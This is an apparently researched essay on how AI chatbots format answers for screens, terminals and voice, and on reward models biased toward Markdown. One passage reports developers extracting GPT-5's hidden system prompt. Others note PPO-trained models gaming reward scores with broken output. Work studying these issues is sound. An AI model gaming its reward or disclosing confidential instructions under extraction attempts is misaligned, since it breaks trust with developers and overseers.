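Trummer and Anderson (2021), in *Optimally Summarizing Data by Small Fact Sets for Concise Answers*, developed a way to choose which facts to tell a listener. In their example, the data is a table of average flight delays by region and season, and the listener expects no delays. The differences between the listener's expectations and the true values add up to an error of 120. Stating two facts, the delays for the South in summer and the East in winter, reduces the error to 80. Stating the averages for winter and for the North instead reduces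 it to 35. Their system looks for the facts that reduce the error most, up to a fixed number. It needs structured data and a sentence template, while a chatbot has to make a similar choice as it writes.

### The same answers, read and heard

In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), Cho, Jedema and colleagues compared how people rated AI answers when reading and when listening, a kind of comparison that is missing for web pages and terminals. They took 80 prompts from Dolly-15K, a set of instructions written by people, had GPT-4 answer them, and converted the answers to speech with Amazon's Polly synthesizer. Three people rated each answer from 0 to 2 on six criteria. Every rater did both a reading task and a listening task, in random order, and could rate a spoken answer only after hearing all of it.

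| Criterion | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Informativeness | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

The drops in the last three rows are statistically significant. The drop for length is equivalent to about a quarter of the ratings falling by one level. Raters could mark an answer down for being too short or too long, but 90% of low length scores were for answers that were too long, and 87.5% of low informativeness scores were for too much information.

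Unlike arena votes, this comparison kept the words the same and changed only the delivery. But the result is mostly about length and density. None of the six criteria concerns formatting, and the comparison included no plain versions of the formatted answers. Either an awkwardly spoken list or a long sentence could make an answer harder to understand.

A developer who asked raters only about helpfulness and correctness would see no difference between reading and listening, and might conclude that readers' labels are suitable for training voice assistants. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of AI judges for speech, simulated spoken preference data by turning Chatbot Arena conversations into synthetic speech, although the original voters had read the answers. If listeners mind length as much as the ratings suggest, readers' labels will be too favorable to long answers.

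### Radio rules and listeners' labels

Cho and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a prompt based on advice for radio reporters, who try to give each idea its own sentence, put the subject near the start, and avoid hyphenated adjectives, tongue twisters and long strings of names or numbers. The prompt also told the model to leave out lists and parentheses and, if a task had many steps, to give the first three to five and ask whether the user was ready for more. A longer version included sample answers.

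The second remedy was SpeechPref, a set of about 20,000 preference pairs from people who heard the answers but could not read them. To get answers that varied in how well they suited speech, the researchers generated them with combinations of three models, four prompts and three levels of randomness, and added the answers that came with Dolly-15K. The 71 annotators heard both answers to the end, in random order, before choosing.

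The reward models trained on SpeechPref received only text, but they could still learn what listeners prefer because the labels came from people who had listened to the answers. This suggests that a reward model can learn at least some of these preferences without processing audio.

The researchers used SpeechPref to train two small open models, Falcon 7B Instruct and OLMo 7B Instruct, with DPO and PPO. Raters listened to 60 pairs of answers for each comparison. The prompts, DPO, and prompts combined with DPO all beat the base models, with wins exceeding losses by 13.5 to 56.7 percentage points. DPO combined with the longer prompt beat that prompt alone by 19.2 points for OLMo and 10 points for Falcon, though with so few pairs the Falcon result could be chance.

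Cho and colleagues report in their abstract that the combined method won or tied 76.2% of comparisons with the base models on average, but their introduction gives 75.3%. The results section gives margins instead of this average, so it doesn't show which figure is right. The difference is too small to matter, but counting ties as successes is a more serious problem, because a model whose answers sounded no better than the base model's could score 100%.

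The effect on the text depended heavily on the starting model:

| Model | Words per answer | Characters that are hard to speak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 182 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, speech prompt | 37 | 0.5 |
| OLMo | 211 | 9.2 |
| OLMo, speech prompt | 141 | 5.9 |
| OLMo, DPO | 175 | 5.7 |
| OLMo, DPO and longer prompt | 96 | 2.9 |
| Falcon | 45 | 0.5 |
| Falcon, DPO and longer prompt | 51 | 0.8 |

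The last column is a rough measure because it counts asterisks and hash signs as well as hyphens and dollar signs, and many synthesizers handle the latter two well.

Falcon's answers were already short. Its best version wrote slightly longer ones with slightly more of these characters, and listeners still preferred them, so brevity and clean text can't be all that listeners want. Its sentences also scored as easier to follow on a standard formula based on word and sentence length. When this version beat the one that had only the longer prompt, a better follow-up question was a reason in 37% of cases and the absence of a list in 12%. In one pair, the losing answer was a numbered list of a chicken, a frog and a turtle, and the winner named three animals in a sentence. These list cases are the study's most direct evidence about formatting, but 12% of the wins in a 60-pair comparison is only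 a few answers.

Training against a reward model still caused the usual problems when the labels came from listeners. Some PPO versions with high reward scores produced broken text or got stuck on one pattern of response, so the researchers chose among versions partly by reading samples.

GPT-4 Turbo with the longer prompt still beat the best Falcon by 10 points. Falcon's answers were sometimes too short. When asked which nation had colonized Goa, it answered only "Portugal", and the rater preferred a longer answer with some background. But GPT-4 Turbo put lists or other content unsuited to speech in 13.6% of its answers, despite the instruction not to.

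### Written style in newer models

Falcon, OLMo 7B and GPT-4 are long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to current assistants. Studies from 2026 suggest that written style persists, at least in small models.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, studied a model that takes in speech and writes text for a synthesizer to read aloud. Its answers averaged 326 words, and 13.5% of their characters were unsuitable for speech. A prompt asking for a spoken style cut the average to 66 words and the unsuitable characters to 3.7%. Yet the answers' average score for suitability as speech, rated by an AI judge from 1 to 5, rose only from 2.91 to 2.94. Preference training alone raised the score by a similarly small amount, but training and the prompt together raised it to 3.44. The researchers suggest that the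 prompt alone may have made answers too short.

The benchmark has only 34 questions, and the judge read the answers without hearing them. Part of the training data was SpeechPref translated into Japanese. SpeechPref's preferences are English speakers' choices between English recordings, so they contain no information about the verb forms and sentence endings that Japanese uses to mark politeness and the speaker's attitude.

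Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026), in *Ready to Speak*, looked at smaller details, such as prices, abbreviations and web addresses. Asked the price of a slice of banana bread, Qwen3-4B wrote "$3.45" even when its prompt asked for text that was easy to speak. They then used a method called FaST, which scores answers on 40 named features and trains the model on the highest-scoring answers. The feature for spelled-out numbers got a weight of +0.33, and the one for numeric formatting got −0.50.

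Fourteen people listened to answers to 20 questions and rated how natural they sounded when read aloud, from 0 to 100. Model answers written for speech averaged 94.7, compared with 68.3 for FaST, 55.9 for DPO and 51.4 for prompting alone. FaST gave the price of banana bread as "three point forty-five dollars". It also learned to favor longer answers because the speakable examples in its training data tended to be longer. Thonet and colleagues suggest setting the weight for brevity to zero or a slightly positive value.

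They also used an automatic test, in which one program speaks the answer, another transcribes the recording, and the score depends on how closely the transcript matches the original text. This test probably exaggerates the problem, because if the voice reads "$3.45" perfectly but the transcript has the price in words, the mismatch counts as an error. The listeners' ratings are better evidence, although the listeners heard only one synthesizer, and another might handle prices differently.

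Software can also rewrite an ordinary answer before speaking it. In tests on a coffee-shop assistant, Thonet and colleagues found that a rewriting step produced slightly more speakable text than FaST, by an automatic count of problem patterns, but increased the average generation time from 1.6 to 3.4 seconds. *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (2025) also uses a separate step for spoken wording, because a model can reason less well when it has to use speech-friendly language. The system converts the reasoning a piece at a time, which shortens the wait.

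Some newer models produce sound directly, without a separate synthesizer, but this doesn't guarantee a conversational style. *SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes answers from text-trained systems that sound scripted when spoken. The researchers built a reward model that processes audio and trained it partly on pairs of dialogues in written and spoken style, with the same voice settings for both. On such pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the spoken version 98.8% of the time without special training. But the researchers had decided in advance that the spoken version should win, and a language model had written it by adding fillers and breaking up sentences. The result shows that a judge can recognize this style, but it doesn't establish that listeners prefer it.

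The same caution applies to *WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which tests speech models on how easy their answers are to listen to, with Gemini as the judge. Its guidelines favor everyday words, short sentences and rhetorical questions. A listener who wants a cooking time might find the questions annoying.

No study appears to have used a current leading model to repeat the comparison of reading and listening. Some newer models evidently still tend to write answers better suited to reading than listening, but it is unknown how much this bothers users of today's best voice assistants.

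### Votes on spoken answers

*Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale AI's voice arena, the largest recent source of listeners' preferences. Users speak their prompts, then read two answers in one mode or hear them in the other. Scale fits a regression with controls for length and Markdown, as it does for text.

The regression's weight for Markdown was 0.31 when users read the answers and 0.07 when they heard them. Between equally strong models, a one-unit lead on the Markdown scale would give a win rate of about 58% for reading and 52% for listening. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the advantage of formatting comes from seeing it. But the two modes had different sets of models and different answers, and one unit may not represent the same amount of Markdown in both.

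The mismatch also occurs in reverse, when people read answers from a model built for spoken conversation. In the reading mode, OpenAI's GPT Realtime gained about 50 points when Scale controlled for style, and most of the gain came from controlling for Markdown. The model seems to have lost votes because its answers were plain.

Users preferred longer answers in both modes, which seems to contradict Cho and colleagues, but both results can be true. In the 2024 study, people rated the same answer lower for length when they heard it, but a long answer that is less appealing in speech can still beat a shorter one that leaves something out. Models built for voice may also give shorter answers than GPT-4 did, so even the longer of two answers may take less than a minute to hear. And Scale's users had to listen to only three seconds of each answer before voting, while SpeechPref's annotators had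 to hear all of it.

The voting screen shown in *Voice Showdown* (Gu, Gosai and Siegel, 2026) has a transcript beside each recording, so the arena isn't a pure test of listening either. Gosai and colleagues attribute the remaining weight on Markdown to users who consult the transcript. That weight might be close to zero on a smart speaker with no screen.

Other voice arenas reveal less about wording. In the Speech Arena run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, both voices read the same script, according to *HeyGen Voice* (2026), so the votes can't favor one way of writing an answer over another. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) introduced a second arena, in which people hold live conversations with two models. Preferred models tended to respond quickly and sound natural. The most preferred model completed only 74.6% of its assigned tasks, compared with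 94.7% for the most successful model. A reward model trained on such votes could learn to score a pleasant, fast voice above a finished task, so having raters hear answers instead of reading them would introduce other biases.

### Whose preferences, and for which requests

SpeechPref reflects the choices of 71 people from countries where English is the main language. Before joining, each had to label ten pairs much as the researchers had. Those who didn't received feedback and another ten pairs. This screening kept careless annotators out, but it may also have excluded people with different ideas of a good spoken answer. Thonet and colleagues also point out that the labels combine helpfulness with suitability for speech, so an answer may have won because it was more accurate, even if it was harder to follow by ear.

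SpeechPref's annotators couldn't see the text, so their labels fit smart speakers better than the many phone apps that show a transcript while they speak. Users of those apps can look back at a number or scan a list. A table on the screen with a one-sentence spoken summary might suit them better than a purely written or purely spoken answer. A single string can't easily provide both, and neither SpeechPref nor Scale's arena tests the combination.

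These studies also don't show what to do with the answers least suited to speech. Cho and colleagues removed prompts that asked for code or long documents. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) describes a model that answers speech with speech, and its rules for rewriting training answers in spoken language exclude answers with long code, complex mathematics or giant tables. These exclusions may not matter much for everyday use, since casual conversation and general questions made up 73% of the prompts in Scale's arena, and each type of technical task made up less than 3%. But people may avoid asking a voice assistant to compare five phones because they expect the answer to be hard to follow.

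## Telling the model where its answer will appear

A model can't observe how its answer will be presented. It writes a string, another program displays or speaks it, and no information about the typeface, screen width or loudspeaker returns to the model. The model can adapt its answer only if someone describes the presentation, as a prompt that asks for speakable answers does, or if the conversation contains clues, and otherwise it follows a default.

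A conversation sometimes reveals where the answer will appear. Someone who writes "my hands are covered in egg, just tell me the time for a hard yolk" probably doesn't want a table. But "how long for a hard yolk?" looks the same whether a person typed it on a laptop or phone or said it to a speaker.

Under the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI uses a system message to tell the model that a conversation is in voice mode, and separate guidelines then apply. In one example, a user asks what to consider when planning a 30th birthday party. A bulleted list of seven topics violates the guidelines because it overloads the listener. The recommended answer mentions the venue, guest list, food and decorations in one sentence and asks whether the user wants more. A user who asks for the causes of the First World War in detail should still get several spoken paragraphs.

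OpenAI also planned to tell models when a developer had limited the length of an answer, so that a model could deliver a long file in parts instead of stopping halfway. The *Model Spec* listed no similar setting for whether the display renders Markdown. One may have existed earlier. A developer in *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, remembered a setting called `interactive` that turned Markdown on or off and appeared only briefly in the documentation.

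Anthropic publishes the system prompts that Claude's web and mobile apps share. An instruction about tables in these prompts applies equally on a wide monitor and a phone, unless the app separately tells Claude which one the person is using.

### OpenAI's API defaults

OpenAI knows that ChatGPT renders Markdown, but not what outside developers do with the answers they get through its API. Starting with the December 17, 2024 version of its o1 model, it made plain text the default for reasoning models in the API. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a developer who wanted Markdown had to put "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line of the developer message, the instructions that an application sends with the user's request.

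Many developers didn't know this. In *OpenAI reasoning models*, Willison says he asked o3-mini to write a software guide and got lists that began with "•" instead of Markdown's hyphen or asterisk. At first he took it for a bug. Such a line looks like a list item in a terminal but may not on a rendered page, because CommonMark doesn't recognize "•" as a list marker, and many renderers would run several of these lines together into one paragraph. Adding the phrase to the same request produced proper Markdown lists. Nikunj Handa of OpenAI agreed that the arrangement was "weird" and said it was a temporary measure for the existing models.

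The phrase also didn't work reliably across models. In the forum thread *O3-mini API*, a developer fixed the formatting of some PHP code by putting the phrase at the start of the user's message, although OpenAI had said to put it elsewhere. In *`o3` / `o4-mini` Restore Markdown Formatting*, another developer tried the phrase when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, and still got plain text. Someone else in that thread had more success with o3 by telling the model that the display required CommonMark and describing the code blocks and lists to use. A third person later wrote that the phrase had seemed to work for a while and then stopped.

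OpenAI's default probably also explains the plain answers that may have cost o3 and o4-mini votes on SEAL Showdown.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, also wrote plain text by default in the API. According to OpenAI's prompting guide for the model, quoted in a forum post called *FYI*, this was because some developers' applications may not support Markdown. In the guide, OpenAI replaced the special phrase with ordinary instructions, such as using Markdown only where it suits the content, and described these as "largely successful".

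Developers soon found signs that OpenAI was adding its own instruction to their requests. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right one. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French. Something else must have supplied the date, and his prompt hadn't replaced it. Other developers got the model to reveal what appears to be the full text. The version in *TO OPENAI* tells GPT-5 that its answer may go to a program or to an app that "might not support special formatting", so it should avoid Markdown, LaTeX and tables unless someone explicitly requests them, though bullet lists are acceptable.

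OpenAI did not publish this message, and models sometimes invent text when people ask for their instructions. But the wording fits both the guide and the behavior developers were seeing.

The *Model Spec* of October 2025 told models to use Markdown unless someone specified otherwise. This is compatible with a hidden message about apps without formatting because of how OpenAI ranks instructions. Messages from OpenAI outrank those from developers, which outrank those from users. The Markdown rule was a "guideline", the weakest kind of instruction in the document. Even a hint from the context could override it, so the hidden message would easily do so. By its own terms, that message gives way to a developer who explicitly asks for Markdown.

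### When plain text is the wrong default

Developers whose displays rendered Markdown were often unhappy with GPT-5. In the thread *The stupid decision to remove markdowns from the GPT-5 API's JSON response*, one developer describes a program that saved answers in a Microsoft Access database and used their Markdown to build a styled web page. The page lost its styling with GPT-5, and only a permanent ten-line system message restored it. In *Issues rendering markdown format when model was set to 'gpt-5-nano'*, another developer reports that code and equations came back as plain text or in inconsistent formats after a switch from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5 nano.

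Several developers wanted an API parameter to control Markdown output. The answer in *Is it possible to enforce gpt-5 to output markdown* was that no such parameter existed.

Written instructions helped, but not always. One participant in the *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5* thread called inconsistent Markdown the main obstacle to using GPT-5 in a finished product. Another saw in the model's reasoning that it needed to use Markdown, but the answer contained none. Giving the model an example seems to have worked better than describing the format. The same person could not get tables back until their instructions included a sample table.

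Dartmouth College had the same problem with Dartmouth Chat, a website that gives people on campus access to GPT-5 and other models. Dartmouth's *Tips for Using the GPT-5 Family of Models* warned that the models would not format code and equations in Markdown by default. Users could paste OpenAI's sample instruction into the chat's system prompt box, and might have to repeat it from time to time. This left the fix to users, who had no reason to know it was needed. Dartmouth's administrators could have covered everyone with one instruction, since all users read answers on the same website.

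These complaints don't show that plain text was the wrong default for the API as a whole. Developers whose apps can't render Markdown had no reason to complain when GPT-5 stopped sending it, so the forum posts came mostly from developers who wanted it.

The earlier calculation about when formatting pays off can be extended to cover defaults. Formatting is again worth +a to readers whose display renders it and −b to the rest, and a share p of readers have rendering. Let s be the share of cases in which someone gives the model a needed instruction and the model follows it. If the default is Markdown, readers without rendering depend on an instruction to turn it off, and the average value is pa − (1 − p)(1 − s)b. If the default is plain text, readers with rendering depend on an instruction to turn formatting on, and the average is pas. The advantage of the Markdown default is the difference:

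(1 − s) × [pa − (1 − p)b]

The part in square brackets is the value of formatting every answer, so a Markdown default is better only when p is above b / (a + b), the same threshold as before. More reliable instructions reduce the loss from choosing the wrong default, but they don't change which default is better. With the invented values a = 0.4, b = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the Markdown default is worse by 0.1 if instructions work half the time and by 0.02 if they work 90% of the time.

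This supports OpenAI's choice of different defaults for ChatGPT, where p is close to 1, and for the API, where OpenAI can't observe p. The weak point was s. If developers could have reliably turned Markdown on with one setting, the plain default would have caused them very little trouble. The formula assumes that instructions work equally well in both directions, but nobody appears to have checked whether it was as hard to get GPT-5 to stop using Markdown as to get it to start.

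### The 2026 *Model Spec* and newer models

An earlier version of the Model Spec, described in OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, had a section called "Use appropriate style", which covered formatting and delivery, from bullet points to voice conversations. In the version of October 29, 2026, OpenAI instead wants style to adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to infer those preferences. Neither Newsroom America nor Constantin mentions what became of the Markdown guideline.

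In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in practice. Guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override. Under the new pages on context, the model should use what it knows about a user without generalizing too far from it.

Formatting will test that advice, because the format people prefer can depend on the display. Suppose a user praises a comparison table on a laptop, and the chatbot remembers that they like tables. The next day, the same user asks for a comparison through a smart speaker. If the memory doesn't include the display, the model could misapply it, just as it could misapply a preference pair that doesn't record what the rater saw. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new document, so the document is an uncertain guide to what they do now.

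OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* describes the model as highly responsive to instructions about format. Its sample instruction makes plain paragraphs the default for conversation, explanations and reports. It reserves headings, bold text and lists for when the user asks for them, the answer compares or ranks things, or prose would be harder to scan. In separate advice on the same model, OpenAI notes that products for customers may need explicit formatting guidance from developers.

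The sample instruction is more about the content than the display. It should still reduce the harm when the model is wrong about the display, because paragraphs work on a web page, on a phone and in a terminal, and one stray pair of asterisks bothers a reader much less than thirty. It would help less with comparisons, where it allows heavier structure.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its current family of models, has no rule about Markdown. According to the guide, the larger model, Astra, writes more concisely and directly than earlier ones. One of the sample prompts does explain that the interface collapses earlier progress updates when the final answer appears, so the answer must make sense without them. This is a good pattern for other display instructions because it gives the reason along with the rule. A model given only the rule "no tables" might produce a five-column list instead.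 If the prompt also states that the screen fits 40 characters on a line, the model has a basis for rejecting both.

Another sample prompt instructs the model to consider who will read an email or message that it drafts for someone else. That instruction might improve a complaint that a customer pastes into a shop's contact form, but the model would still need to be told that the form doesn't render Markdown. Only the customer could tell it, and they may not know.

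An agent with the right tools can sometimes check how its output is displayed. For visual work, the GPT-5.5 guide recommends that the model render what it has made, inspect the result for clipped or missing content, and revise it. An agent could check a table at phone width in the same way. Each check takes time, so this suits a report or web page better than a quick chat reply. It also works only if the test screen resembles the reader's.

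### Converting the answer afterward

Developers can instead change the answer after the model has written it. The agent OpenClaw does this for messaging apps in three steps, described in detail in its documentation.

First, a parser reads the Markdown once and separates it into plain text and a list of positions where bold text, links and other styles apply. The program then cuts the text into pieces short enough for the app. Finally, it writes each piece in the app's own markup. For the sentence "Put the eggs in **once the water boils**", the results are:

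| App | What OpenClaw sends |
|---|---|
| Slack | `Put the eggs in *once the water boils*` |
| Telegram | `Put the eggs in <b>once the water boils</b>` |
| Signal | `Put the eggs in once the water boils`, with bold from position 16 to 36 |

OpenClaw cuts the plain text before adding Telegram's tags, and if the cut falls inside a bold phrase, it restarts the bold in the second message. If it added the tags first, the same cut would leave one message with no closing tag and the next with no opening tag.

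Small differences between apps can still cause errors. Signal counts positions in UTF-16 code units, and most emojis take up two. If the egg sentence began with an egg emoji and a space, the bold phrase would run from 19 to 39. A program that counted the emoji as one character would start the bold at the space before "once" and leave the last letter of "boils" plain. In Telegram's HTML, an answer that contains `<` for "less than" can break the markup unless the converter escapes the character.

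OpenClaw can convert tables to code blocks or bullets, or a developer can turn conversion off, which sends the vertical bars unchanged. According to its documentation, it sends messages to Slack in the older markup, so it doesn't use Slack's newer support for tables. Converters, like instructions to the model, need updating whenever the apps change.

Conversion is more dependable than an instruction in that the program applies the same rule to every answer and formats it for a known app. Conversion also makes use of the Markdown, because the marks identify headings and list items. A developer with a good converter should therefore want the model to write Markdown even for apps that can't display it.

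Adding formatting to plain text is much harder than removing it. One participant in the GPT-5 thread recommended getting a plain answer first and having a second, specially trained model add the formatting. An engineer who transcribed technical documents objected that the plain text no longer distinguished subscripts from ordinary characters, so the second model could only guess.

A converter also depends on Markdown that parses correctly. If the model closes a code block too early, as in the failures that Lee and Kang measured, the parser records the wrong structure and every app receives the same mistake. Markers that the converter doesn't support pass through as text. *GPT‑5.3 Instant Responses Include `:::writing` Wrapper Around Generated Content*, a report from a user of another company's chat app, describes answers wrapped in literal `:::writing` markers. The model's explanation was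 that the markers identify finished text for copying, such as an email. If that is right, the model was writing for a display that the other app didn't have. This is only one report, and a model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence.

Even perfect conversion can't change how an answer is organized. Suppose someone asks which of ten phones to buy, and the model responds with a table that lists five facts about each. Converting the table to bullets produces ten items with five facts each, and a reader who wants the longest battery life has to check all ten. A model told that its answer would appear on a small screen could have recommended two phones and explained the choice. The converter can't do this because it has no information about which facts matter to the person who asked.

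Length causes the same difficulty in speech, and removing the marks from a 180-word answer doesn't shorten it. References to the layout also stop making sense, because a listener can't find "the options in bold" or "the third column". A second language model could rewrite the answer, but it can introduce mistakes, and it also needs a description of the display.

The two remedies therefore work best together. A developer can tell the model about conditions that affect the content, such as whether the answer will appear on a small screen or be read aloud, and use software to handle formatting marks such as asterisks.

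### Long conversations and changes of device

Instructions given at the start of a conversation may lose their effect. In the guidance that *FYI* quotes, OpenAI said that GPT-5 could occasionally follow Markdown instructions less closely in long conversations, and recommended repeating them every three to five user messages. OpenAI reported that this produced consistent results, but gave no failure rates with or without the reminders.

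Small failure rates add up over a conversation. If a model follows a formatting instruction in 98% of its replies, and the failures are independent, it gets through a 20-reply conversation without a mistake only 67% of the time. One failure in 20 replies is a minor annoyance for a terminal user, but a program that builds a web page from each reply, as in the Access example, could produce a broken page in a third of conversations.

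The failures probably aren't independent. The developer recovered tables by adding a sample table, which is some evidence that models copy the formatting they have already seen. If so, one plain reply makes the next more likely to be plain, and a model that has written ten replies with headings may keep using them after an instruction to stop.

This would be a particular problem when someone starts a conversation on a laptop and continues it on a phone or by voice, because the opening instruction would be out of date and the earlier replies would all be in the wrong style.

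An application could rewrite the opening instruction to describe the new device, but from GPT-6.2 onward, editing an earlier message makes the API drop the model's stored reasoning from the conversation. This can lower the quality of the model's answers and make it repeat work. The API's `instructions` field is now a better place for the information. Since the same release, the API has put the field's text after the conversation instead of before it, and OpenAI recommends the field for guidance that applies only to the current request. An application could use it to state the user's display with every request, so that the instruction is always current and is the last thing the model reads, much like the reminders that OpenAI recommended for GPT-5.

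OpenAI doesn't present this change as a fix for formatting, and its guide includes no test of whether it works as one. A developer could test this by replaying the same long conversations with the display instruction at the start, at the end, or repeated every few messages. Each conversation would switch from a web page to a terminal halfway through, and the developer would count the Markdown marks in each reply after the switch.

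## Correcting the reward for the display

Developers can correct a reward model's preference for formatting in two ways. They can make the reward format-blind, so that an answer gets the same score with or without Markdown. Or they can make it surface-aware, so that formatting raises the score on displays where it helps and lowers the score where it makes the answer harder to read. Most published methods aim for a format-blind reward.

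Suppose someone asks how long to boil small, medium and large eggs for soft, medium and hard yolks. One answer is a table of nine times, and another gives the same nine times in sentences. The table is easier to use on a web page, and the sentences are easier to follow on a voice call. With the invented values from earlier (+0.4 where formatting helps and −0.8 where it doesn't), the three kinds of reward would score the pair like this:

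| Reward | Table's lead on a web page | Table's lead on a voice call |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from rendered pages | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Format-blind | 0 | 0 |
| Surface-aware | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The format-blind reward doesn't score the better answer higher in either case. In the KL formula, a reward gap of zero multiplies the odds of a table by exp(0), or 1, so a chatbot that used tables for 90% of such questions before training would still do so afterward, even on voice calls. A format-blind reward can keep preference training from making heavy formatting worse, but training with it can't teach a chatbot when to use a table.

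### Switching off ten features

SteerRM, a method Sun and colleagues developed, makes a reward model less sensitive to Markdown without retraining it. It finds internal signals that respond to Markdown formatting and switches them off while the model scores an answer.

The method starts with pairs of answers that differ only in their marks. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions with Markdown answers, then copied each answer without the marks. After filtering, the researchers had 500 pairs, divided equally among code, mathematics, reasoning and chat. For each pair, the format bias is the score gap

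Δ = r(Markdown version) − r(plain version)

To find the signals behind this gap, they used sparse autoencoders. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, most of which respond to many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which here had 131,072 features per layer. Many of these features respond to something recognizable, such as the double asterisks around bold text. Other researchers had already trained autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, and all six reward models in the main test had the same architecture.

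Sun and colleagues measured how much more active each feature was on the Markdown version of each pair. They wanted features that rose strongly and by a similar amount every time, so they rescaled both quantities to run from 0 to 1 and calculated

feature score = average rise / (variation in the rise + a small constant)

A feature with an average rise of 0.6 and a variation of 0.1 scores about 6, while one with a larger rise of 0.8 but a variation of 0.4 scores only about 2. SteerRM selects the ten features with the highest scores. When the reward model scores a new answer, SteerRM converts the model's activations into features at the relevant layers, sets the selected ones to zero, and converts the rest back into activations.

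Most of the top 100 candidates were in layers 1 to 3 of the model's 32. But the search covered only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders reproduced the reward models' later activations poorly. The search therefore can't rule out that later layers also represent formatting, perhaps in a less literal way.

On RM-Bench's Hard split, where the wrong answer has the style that reward models usually favor, average accuracy rose 7.3 points, from 46.2% to 53.5%. On Easy, where the right answer has that style, accuracy fell 5.1 points, from 88.1% to 83.0%, as one would expect when formatting stops helping the right answer. On Normal, where both answers have the same style, it fell about one point.

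The gap between Easy and Hard narrowed from about 42 points to 30, so most of the style preference remained. Length probably accounts for much of the remaining gap, because the answers in the Hard comparisons also differ in length, and switching off Markdown features doesn't remove that difference.

A higher Hard score isn't always an improvement. A cruder method tested in the same study subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations. It raised one Skywork reward model's Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5% but cut its Easy accuracy from 88.9% to 20.8%. The model had gone from favoring the style that usually wins to penalizing it, even when the answer was right.

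SteerRM's result has a possible confound. Converting activations into features and back changes the reward by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 in the first ten layers, even without setting any feature to zero. The main comparison doesn't test the conversion alone, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from removing the formatting features.

The method needs no human labels, but it needs access to the reward model's weights and a suitable autoencoder. Developers should select features separately for each reward model. When Sun and colleagues applied Skywork's features to the Tülu 3 reward model, its Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and its overall accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0%.

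The tests measured how accurate the scores were, not how a chatbot would behave after training on them. A chatbot might learn to use headings in capital letters or bullets typed as "•", which the ten features may not detect. The correction is also the same for every display, including new ones.

### Deleting formatted answers or scoring them twice

A simpler idea is to remove formatted answers from the reward model's training data. Zhang and colleagues found that this didn't stop DPO from increasing the use of lists. Deleting every pair in which an answer had bold text or a list also removed 57% of their preference pairs.

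As an alternative, they trained a reward model with two outputs, a quality score q and a format score f. The sum q + f has to explain the raters' choices, as a single reward would. For each batch of answers, training also minimizes a second loss:

|correlation of q with the format count| − correlation of f with the format count

The format count is the number of bold words or list items in an answer. This loss pushes q to have no correlation with formatting, while f takes on as much of it as possible. Developers then discard f and use q as the reward. (The paper says at one point that the evaluation uses only the format score, but this looks like a slip, since training makes that score follow the formatting.)

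Because fewer than 2% of answers had bold text, many batches had none and gave no usable correlation. The researchers grouped the pairs that had bold text and skipped the second loss for batches without any. With the stronger of two penalties on bold text, these changes raised accuracy on ordinary chat questions from 81.5% to 97.5%.

The table compares the two approaches. The last three columns show accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, after the researchers removed pairs in which formatting might have influenced the label.

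| Training | Chose bold | Chose lists | Chat | Difficult chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 81.4% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 89.7% |

Both methods brought the preferences close to 50%, but deleting pairs made the reward model worse at judging content. The two-score model kept nearly all its accuracy on chat and improved on reasoning.

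Removing the correlation between quality and formatting can go too far, though. If answers with lists really are more complete on average, an accurate quality score should correlate with lists, and the penalty would make the score too low for those answers. The method needs no new labels, but developers have to retrain the reward model and write a counter for each kind of formatting, because a chatbot could get around counters for bold text and lists by using tables.

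A developer could use the format score f that Zhang and colleagues discard to adjust the reward for each display, by calculating q + w × f with a different weight w for each one. In the egg example, if f favored the table by 0.4, w would be 1 for the web page and −2 for the voice call. This might take few labels, since the developer would estimate only one number per display. But a single weight couldn't reward bold text on a phone while penalizing a wide table there. No published study appears to have tried this method.

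Developers who use an AI judge can remove the formatting marks from both answers before the judge reads them. Soumik recommends either doing this or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but tested neither among the nine strategies in the experiment. One strategy that was tested combined step-by-step reasoning, a scoring guide and swapping the order of the answers. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels from 58.0% to 69.5%, but did not reduce the model's preference for Markdown, which went from +0.68 to +0.73.

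Stripping formatting takes little compute and works with any judge, but it can turn a table into a string of disconnected words and hide a broken code block. It is better suited to comparing the facts in two answers than to comparing how they would look to a reader.

### Making the display an input

A surface-aware reward model needs the display as an input, along with the prompt and the answer. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

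P(A beats B on display s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

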